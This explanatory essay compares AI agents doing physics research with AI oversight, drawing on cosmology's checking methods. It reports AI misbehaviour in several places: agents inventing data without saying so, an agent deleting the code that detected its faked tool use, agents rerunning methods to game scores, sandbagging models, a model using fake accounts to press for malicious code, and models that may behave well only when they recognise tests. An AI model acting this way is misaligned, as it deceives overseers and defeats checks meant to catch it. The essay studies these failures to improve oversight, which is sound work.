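Researchers can settle such rules beforehand because they run the analysis themselves. AI agents can now do much of that work. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can download data, write and run programs, read the output and choose its next step. In 2024, an agent system for measuring cosmological parameters still needed a person to review every response. Its successor, described in *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents* (2025), can complete a whole research task without human involvement. In particle physics, *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that agents given only public collider data and earlier papers have reproduced measurements of the Higgs boson.

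*Agentic Re-Casting using Agentic Re-Simulations* (2026) calls physics agents "extremely efficient interfaces" to specialist software, which is a fair description of most of them. But someone also has to decide which data to leave out, which corrections to apply and when to stop, and an agent can now do this too.

### Many defensible answers

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, asked agents to reproduce a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The study had measured their spread around the centre as about 2.7 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Its description of the method left three choices open: which stars to include, whether to ignore the sky close to the galaxy's disc, and whether to correct a small known offset in the distance data. The first choice had three options and the others had two each, which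 made 12 possible analyses. Wang and colleagues fixed all 12 in advance and ran them. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one was close to 2.70.

That match is weak evidence that the agents followed the original reasoning. If 12 answers were spread evenly over that range, one of them would fall within about 0.06 of any value in it. The paper mentioned the distance correction, but the agents did not connect it with the final fit until the 12 results showed how much it mattered. Human authors are partly responsible for such gaps. Wang and colleagues also examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, and 11 of them left at least one necessary choice unspecified.

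A person could run 12 analyses, but an agent can run thousands. Alexander, Gouskos and colleagues (2026), in *CosmoAgent*, had eight language models search for alternatives to the standard cosmological model, with 1,000 proposed theories each. A conventional program worked out what each theory predicted and compared it with real supernova and galaxy data. The researchers ranked the theories by the Akaike information criterion:

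AIC = χ² + 2k

where χ² measures how badly a theory fits the data and k is its number of adjustable parameters. Lower is better. The standard model has χ² = 1645.28 and k = 3, so its AIC is 1651.28. The best theory had χ² = 1637.95 and k = 5, for an AIC of 1647.95. In all, 1,099 of the 8,000 theories beat the standard model.

By the usual approximation, two meaningless extra parameters would improve χ² by that much in about 2.6% of datasets. But that figure applies to a theory chosen in advance, and searching through many theories makes a lucky fit more likely. The winners from seven of the eight models reduce to the same theory, so the 8,000 theories are far from independent and there is no simple correction for the size of the search.

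Alexander and colleagues do not claim to have found evidence against the standard model. It scores better than all eight winners under a criterion that penalizes each parameter more heavily. They also ran a smaller search on artificial data generated from the standard model, and none of the 250 theories beat it. This is mildly reassuring, but one search on one artificial dataset can't show how often a search of 8,000 theories would produce a false winner.

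### How agents score

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) splits 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written with the papers' authors. The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22% on average and 39% counting its best result from several runs. Agents often gave up early, citing a lack of computing power, or replaced a difficult method with a simpler one.

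Those models are now old. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 newer ones in November 2026 on 56 projects from nine areas of physics. Forty-two physicists wrote the projects, basing them on their own research. An agent gets a short brief, like one from a supervisor, and up to ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement that the physicist considered essential to a valid study. Another AI model judges whether it meets those requirements. Each model tried each project three times.

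| Model | Tries with correct numbers | Tries that passed | Projects passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 12.5% |

Agents often complete much of a task without finishing it. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on 93 reproduction tasks from several disciplines but fully reproduced only 13 results. Agents do better on short tasks. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), two Claude models completed all three tasks that involved using astronomy software, though each had only one try.

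These scores may soon be out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives the example of CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing published computations. In 2024 no model scored above 21% on its hardest tasks, but one released in late 2025 reached 78%.

In the most detailed example from astronomy, Zhou (2026) built and tested a system for X-ray data, described in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*. The system wrote its own analysis tools and remeasured the polarization of X-rays from Cygnus X-1, a black hole that orbits a star. This took seven hours and cost $55. All 14 quantities were within three sigma of the published values, but all ten that concerned the strength of the polarization were too low, by up to 2.4 sigma.

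The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both analyses used the same observations. They therefore share much of the random noise, which makes a two-sigma gap between them harder to attribute to chance than the same gap between separate observations. The agents reported the pattern but did not find its cause. A related project traced it to the way the analysis weighted individual X-ray detections.

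### Wrong answers that look right

*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested the 2025 system cmbagent on 18 tasks. On 14 short calculations, it scored 0.85 out of 1 when it could consult the software's documentation and almost zero when it could not. The main failure was code that ran normally but produced a believable, incorrect curve. The other four tasks were harder, and on these the system often returned physically inconsistent posteriors with no warning. One was to estimate the Hubble constant from supernova data that cannot determine it, because without a separate distance measurement a bright, distant supernova looks the same as a fainter, nearer one. A reliable agent should point this out.

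In a study by You and colleagues, physicists read all 168 runs by one version of GPT-6 Astra. Of the runs that failed, 48% involved reasoning that was not rigorous enough and 34% involved poor judgement about what mattered. Mistakes in the physics itself were not the main problem. A typical error was to check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. An agent would do this in the 100-measurement example if it tested its program on simulated readings without the 0.3 offset.

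Agents also make up data. Zhou cites an experiment in which researchers gave seven models tasks with missing or insufficient data and forbade them to report failure. The models produced artificial data in 57% of runs and failed to disclose it in 21%. When the researchers allowed them to report failure, undisclosed cases fell to 3%. Asking agents to review themselves seems to help less. In another study Zhou cites, agents most often failed by finding a flaw in their own work and still reporting the original conclusion.

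### The same question, asked again

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 25 of You and colleagues' projects at least once, but even on those it failed 29 of 75 tries. A researcher without the answers would have trouble telling which runs had succeeded. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on biological images, looked for outward signs of success, such as a run's length. When three runs of the same task disagreed, the longest was the best in only 20 of 70 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

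Repeated runs can also agree closely in most cases but differ sharply in a few. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes an agent that extracts limits on dark matter from published papers. Its developers ran it twice on the same papers and compared the 92 that gave usable results both times. The typical change in its error was about 0.5%, but for seven papers it was at least 26%. The two largest changes arose because the agent chose different physical scenarios or ways of rescaling the numbers.

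The wording of the prompt can matter even more. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents the same data and question but different personas, in fields such as public health and political science. The agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. Reading the reports did little to expose this, since 78% of them satisfied a majority of human experts.

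Researchers also can't treat multiple agents as independent analysts. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave the same stock market data to 150 agents. For one question, all 50 that used Claude Opus chose the same family of measures, while 87% of the 100 that used Claude Sonnet chose a different one. When the choice of measures is in doubt, the 50 Opus agents therefore count as only one analysis.

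Human teams rarely have time to try every reasonable version of an analysis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) argues that agents could make trying many versions routine, so that papers report how much an answer depends on the analyst's choices. But the same tools also make it easy to run a hundred versions and publish only the most convenient one.

### Checking takes time

Grosso et al. warn that checking an agent's complex analysis can become as hard as writing it. You et al. ran into this problem. Their physicists read the runs and found that the grading had wrongly failed nine of the 168. They did not attempt the same review for systems in which one agent delegates work to others, because those records are too difficult to read by hand.

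In *Beyond AI as Assistants*, Xu and Borrett (2026) let agents explore maps from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope with no set goal. One of the resulting AI-written papers offered "scale-cut recommendations", meaning advice on which angular scales to leave out. The telescope's own team had already run far more extensive tests that justified using much finer scales, and it objected to Xu and Borrett's presentation of the AI results. Xu and Borrett corrected the presentation and now advise "much caution". It took specialists to recognize the limits of work that the agents had produced cheaply.

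Software can do some of the checking. In Zhou's system, every new tool must pass automatic tests and then a review by a model from a different company. When Zhou planted 65 defects, the automatic tests missed 47, and the reviewing model missed only one of those. But the model also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes, so if a tenth of all submissions were faulty, about five of every six rejections would be mistaken. Planted defects, like injected signals, also only test for faults that someone has thought of.

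### Simulated data until the end

Grosso and colleagues propose a rule modelled on blind analysis. Agents should develop and tune a method using only simulated data, and use the real data only for the final statistical test. This prevents the agent from adapting the method to chance fluctuations in the real data. The final run may also expose bugs that the simulations did not.

In CosmoAgent, by contrast, how well each theory fitted the real data influenced which theories the models tried next. When Alexander and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen theories instead, none beat the standard model. This feedback helps to find theories that fit well, whether the fit comes from physics or from noise.

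One drawback of the rule is that agents cannot learn to handle faults in real data that simulators leave out. GstLAL, the gravitational-wave search, works well partly because it learns from real detector noise, and the SimBIG team did not discover that its networks disagreed until it applied them to a real survey. A less strict version could let agents use real data that do not reveal the answer, such as time-shifted recordings. The rule would also exclude open-ended exploration like Xu and Borrett's, unless researchers had a second dataset for testing what the agents found.

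Researchers also need to decide what happens if the final run goes wrong. The Dark Energy Survey's team could remove a faulty slice of data fairly because it had seen the failed tests but not the cosmological results. An agent's analysis could include a similar stage, in which the agent sees the test results before the scientific results.

Withholding the data also doesn't make an agent fully blind, because language models learn from published papers. Ye and colleagues found that models that couldn't run code still answered up to 8% of the study's tasks correctly. An agent may therefore know what earlier teams found in the same survey and which choices changed their results.

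Instructions alone may not keep an agent away from the data. Zhou describes an experiment in which a coding agent that could modify itself received a score for not faking its use of tools. It deleted the code that detected the fakes, got a perfect score and kept faking. Zhou's own system uses the computer's operating system to block agents from the code that checks them, and researchers could block access to real data in the same way.

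Grosso and colleagues argue for the rule but don't test it experimentally, and none of the agent studies described here compares agents that follow it with agents that don't. Such a test looks feasible. Organizers could create artificial surveys with hidden parameters, let half the agents see the final data while they work, and compare the two groups' errors.

### Why a proof is easier to check

Mathematicians have a much better safeguard in proof checkers such as Lean. The author writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether any person has followed it. Grosso and colleagues think such checking has been crucial to recent progress, because agents can try bold ideas and the checker rejects the ones that fail.

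Suppose that AI agents write a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and the proof checker Lean accepts it. People would not have to follow the proof to know that the theorem is true, but they would still have to read the theorem's statement, including the condition about the force, to be sure that it means what they think it means.

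The theorem would be about the equations, though, not about water. Real water cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations would have to stop describing it accurately before the speed became infinite, and only experiments could show where. Every claim about the universe moves from a mathematical description to the thing described, and no axioms can settle whether the description is right.

Machines can still check much of the work leading up to that step. Lean could verify the theorem that a network's training loss is lowest when it returns the true posterior for the simulator's data. In CosmoAgent, a fixed program derives each theory's equations and rejects those that fail its checks, and the language model cannot override it. Software can also confirm that code gives the same result when run twice and that every number in a report comes from a recorded calculation, as Zhou's system does.

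Statistical procedures can go through similar checks. *IRIS-HEP 2026 Statistical Ecosystem Blueprint White Paper* (Feickert and Galli, 2026) describes how CMS, one of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, prepares its statistical models for publication. Analysts put them in a central repository, where software validates the input files, rebuilds each model and runs standard statistical methods on it. An observatory could add coverage tests on simulated data to such a system. But BICEP2's 2014 analysis could have passed every check, because the signal was real and the mistake was about its source.

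## Applying these methods to AI claims that people cannot check

Data from another telescope exposed BICEP2's mistake within a year, but people who rely on an AI system's conclusions may have no independent data to check them against. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic drafted a report on the risks from its own models, then asked one of them, Claude Mythos 5, whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. To check that review thoroughly, a person would have to search the same material again.

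Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not do or check unaided. The work might be a safety assessment, a research finding or a proposal for new experiments. As in cosmology, there is often no ground truth to compare it with.

Physicists have drawn part of this comparison. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues write that "systematics" in physics, "model misspecification" in statistics and "distribution shift" in machine learning are overlapping descriptions of one problem. Grosso and colleagues, citing a 2025 talk by the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho, describe a general move from algorithms with built-in guarantees to systems that researchers can only test after training. Both papers are about machine learning as a tool for physics. More specific parallels, such as that between injected signals and audits of AI models, are inferences from how the methods work.

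### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Astronomers train and test networks on simulations with known parameters before applying them to the sky. The nearest practice in AI is to train a system on problems that people can judge and then rely on it for harder ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

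PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the strong model trained on its labels, and C is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct answers. If W is 60%, C is 90% and S is 75%, the PGR is 0.5.

Researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor model no better than GPT-2, but let it keep confident answers that contradicted those labels. On standard language tasks, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, where it usually closed only about a tenth of the gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels.

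A student can outperform its supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes have no pattern. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of claims at random. With thousands of labels, the student does best by learning the true rule, just as noise averages out over 100 readings. If the supervisor instead approves every false claim that is well written, a capable student can learn to do the same, and more labels will not help, just as more readings would not remove the instrument's 0.3 offset. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than the small model's errors were for their large models.

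Wen, Qiu and colleagues later gave the problem itself to AI. Their paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describes agents that propose training methods, run the experiments and try again. Anthropic reports that nine agents working in parallel reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat data after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But calculating a PGR requires correct answers, so on a question that nobody can answer, C is unknown and researchers could not tell a recovery of 97% from one of 10%.

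### Research with a measurable goal

Some safety research does have a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests already measure, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. Each test's score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

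closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, so a method had to close some of the gap on every test to score above zero. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary mean is 0.33 but its geometric mean is zero.

Several of the safeguards resemble blind analysis. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the software froze the text before any result came back. Each behaviour also had a hidden test, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing its data. On all ten behaviours, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

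The comparison with people is less clear. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, while each agent figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the best result favors lucky attempts, which would inflate the figure by about 2.6 standard deviations on average if all 150 methods were equally good. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the comparison as direct. The hidden test is better evidence because the leading methods were selected using other tests.

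The check for side effects was weak. It rejected a method only if a general ability fell by clearly more than chance would explain, which for following instructions meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, but the score for following instructions fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten, even though several runs started from the same model and so were not fully independent.

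A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks this model does not recognize. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that the results may not extend to research without such tests.

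*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is about that second kind of research. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the work of showing that each new generation of AI is safe. It argues that even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work, the plan could convince people that a system is safe when it is badly misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. An honest agent can produce a wrong safety argument for the same reason that BICEP2's team could announce a wrong discovery.

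### Research without a score

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge research that has no automatic score. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to rate them. Models then chose the better of two proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the human preference on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

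Fable 5's errors do not look random. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Combined with its overall accuracy, this implies that it was right on only four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models shown two such proposals give too much weight to how well each answers the question. If so, asking the model again would mostly repeat the mistake.

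The human answers needed a lot of work before they could serve as a standard. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, not much better than guessing between two options. It rose to 68% for revised scores that researchers felt strongly about, and to 77% when the team also required a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale.

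This selection makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out the close cases. A galaxy survey that catalogues only bright galaxies has the same limitation. A model that reached 77% on these pairs would have shown that it can recognize clear differences, but its judgement of close cases would remain untested.

### Hiding a fault for auditors to find

LIGO's secret injection tested whether scientists could find a signal that their colleagues had planted. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting supposed flaws in the software that scores a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that the software gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated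 the model. The three that could examine its internal numbers and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

AI agents have attempted the same audit. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues report that an agent identified the hidden goal in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Those figures come from the models of mid-2025 and are weak evidence about current ones. Pooling helped even though the investigations used the same model, because separate runs explored different leads.

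Audits do worse when the planted fault is designed to stay hidden. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues studied whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which concealed their abilities, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Tests that relied only on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly.

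Developers now use planted faults as evidence about real models. One supporting claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that experience with deliberately adverse training suggests severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" in the models the report covers. This inference has the same weakness as an injection study, because a fault that arises on its own during training may not resemble any that researchers know how to create.

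### Judges that share their mistakes

Another way to check a claim is to ask several models to judge it, but this helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose two models judge whether claims are true, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of claims and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. When they agreed, they would be wrong about 6% of the time.

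If they actually agree on 92% of claims, both must be right on 76% and both wrong on 16%. Their shared verdict is then wrong 17% of the time, barely better than the 20% for one model alone. A simple measure of the overlap is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

which is 0 for independent errors and 0.75 in this example. Goel, Strüber and colleagues developed a more refined version in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). It uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and distinguishes between different wrong answers. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers had allowed for differences in ability.

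Calculating κ for errors requires a set of questions with known answers. On questions that nobody can answer, high agreement between two models could mean that both are right or that they share a mistake. The four teams who imaged M87* could at least use artificial data to find out which shapes their programs tended to produce.

Many oversight systems use models closely related to the ones they assess anyway. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to look for cheating, and their behavioural audits used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent the scenarios and grade the answers. Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report began with a declaration of its conflict of interest, according to The Next Web. That review could still add something, because the model read internal documents that many outside reviewers never see, but its judgement may have had the same weaknesses as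 the models under assessment.

### Looking for contradictions

Cosmologists split their data to see whether two parts give the same answer. People can test an AI system in a similar way by asking it related questions whose answers must be consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out this approach and reports that a strong chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time. A person can tell that two equivalent chess positions should have the same evaluation without knowing what the right evaluation is.

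Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) by measuring how much money a bettor could make from a forecaster's contradictions. Say a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. A bettor could sell the model a 60-cent ticket on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, for a certain profit of at least 20 cents. The researchers also found that forecasters that were more consistent by this measure tended to prove more accurate.

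Because of that correlation, consistency is useful before the answers are known, but it can't replace them. A model that gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite 10% is perfectly consistent, even if the right figure for the event is 30%. Similarly, an instrument that always reads 0.3 too high gives consistent readings.

Choosing the right questions matters as much as choosing how to split data. Rewording a question at random will mostly expose random errors. To find out whether a model changes its answers to agree with its users, a researcher would have to ask the same question twice and change only the opinion the user seems to hold. As with the two instruments, the researcher has to suspect the fault before designing a test for it.

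### An outside review of a safety claim

In August 2026 Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

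Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

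The doubt about detection matters because a search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found something. Suppose a set of tests would expose a dangerous model 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If people thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the model was dangerous, a clean result should lower that to

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 7.2%

LIGO's scientists can measure the rate for signals they inject instead of guessing a figure like 30%. Audits with planted faults are the closest equivalent for AI, but each covers only a few kinds of fault.

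The argument from limited ability is easier to check, since people can test whether a model can do something dangerous. But it no longer applies once a model is capable enough, and the reviewers found the existing evidence on alignment too weak to support a different argument. The argument from ability can fail even earlier if a model hides what it can do, which is why Anthropic's report also has to claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

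METR later had much more access when it studied how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

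Outsiders cannot repeat METR's assessment because they cannot see the redacted evidence. The Event Horizon Telescope, by contrast, published its data, so Miyoshi's group could dispute the ring and Lai and colleagues could test the objection.

### Where an AI system differs from the sky

Unlike a galaxy, an AI system may behave differently because it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in such tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognized that they were being tested.

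The test results alone cannot settle this. Let m be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not recognize a test, and a the share of tests it recognizes. If it always behaves well in those, the observed rate is

r = (1 − a) × m

Suppose r falls from 10% to 2%. Training could have reduced m to 2%, or m could still be 10% while the model recognizes 80% of the tests. More tests of the same kind would only measure r more precisely. Astronomers resolve a similar ambiguity in lensed images by also measuring the speeds of stars. For AI, the additional data might come from tests that are harder to recognize or from measurements of the model's internal activity. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

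Developers can also train a system on the test used to evaluate it, a problem with no counterpart in astronomy. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, close to the released version's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used scores from that audit to improve the training data, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the results on hidden tests in the main experiment. The researchers did, though, reject any method that made the model more likely to notice that it was being evaluated.

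Another difference is that the universe has some matter share whether or not anyone can measure it, but it is less obvious that one research proposal is better than another in the same sense. TASTE can only use expert agreement as its standard, so if the experts share a mistaken view of which research matters, a model that correctly disagrees with them will lose points.

AI systems are much easier to study in other ways. Cosmologists have only one sky to observe, and the resulting cosmic variance limits what they can learn, but AI researchers can run the same model many times. If it never fails in N independent runs, its failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. After 10,000 runs without a failure, that limit is 0.03%. The limit applies only to situations like those tested, and it may still be too loose to rule out rare failures that matter. A model that fails on average once in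 a million tasks would very probably pass 10,000 runs, but would fail about 100 times in 100 million tasks.

Researchers can also search complete records of what a model did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 records found three incidents but missed a group of relevant records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

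Astronomers cannot search the past this thoroughly. The search did find all four known cases again, but that is a small test, since a search that caught only 80% of incidents would find all four about 41% of the time. Claude was also searching for misbehaviour by other Claude models, so it may overlook the same kinds of misbehaviour that they do. Planting a few hundred artificial incidents in the records would give a better estimate of how many the search misses.

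Because researchers can copy and inspect a model, they can also run the kind of controlled experiments on it that cosmologists cannot run on the universe. They can change one sentence in a prompt and leave everything else the same, or alter the model's internal numbers and observe the effect. Researchers can use these experiments to investigate why a model reached a conclusion, though the tools for interpreting its internal activity have the same limits as those for any other neural network.

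Astronomers have more time to resolve uncertainty than AI companies do. They have disagreed about the expansion rate for years, and they can publish both values and wait for better measurements. A company that has trained a new model must decide whether to use it, and unresolved questions about its safety delay that decision only if the company chooses to wait. On 5 November, METR published its judgement that the models of 15 July, almost four months earlier, might have crossed a warning threshold.
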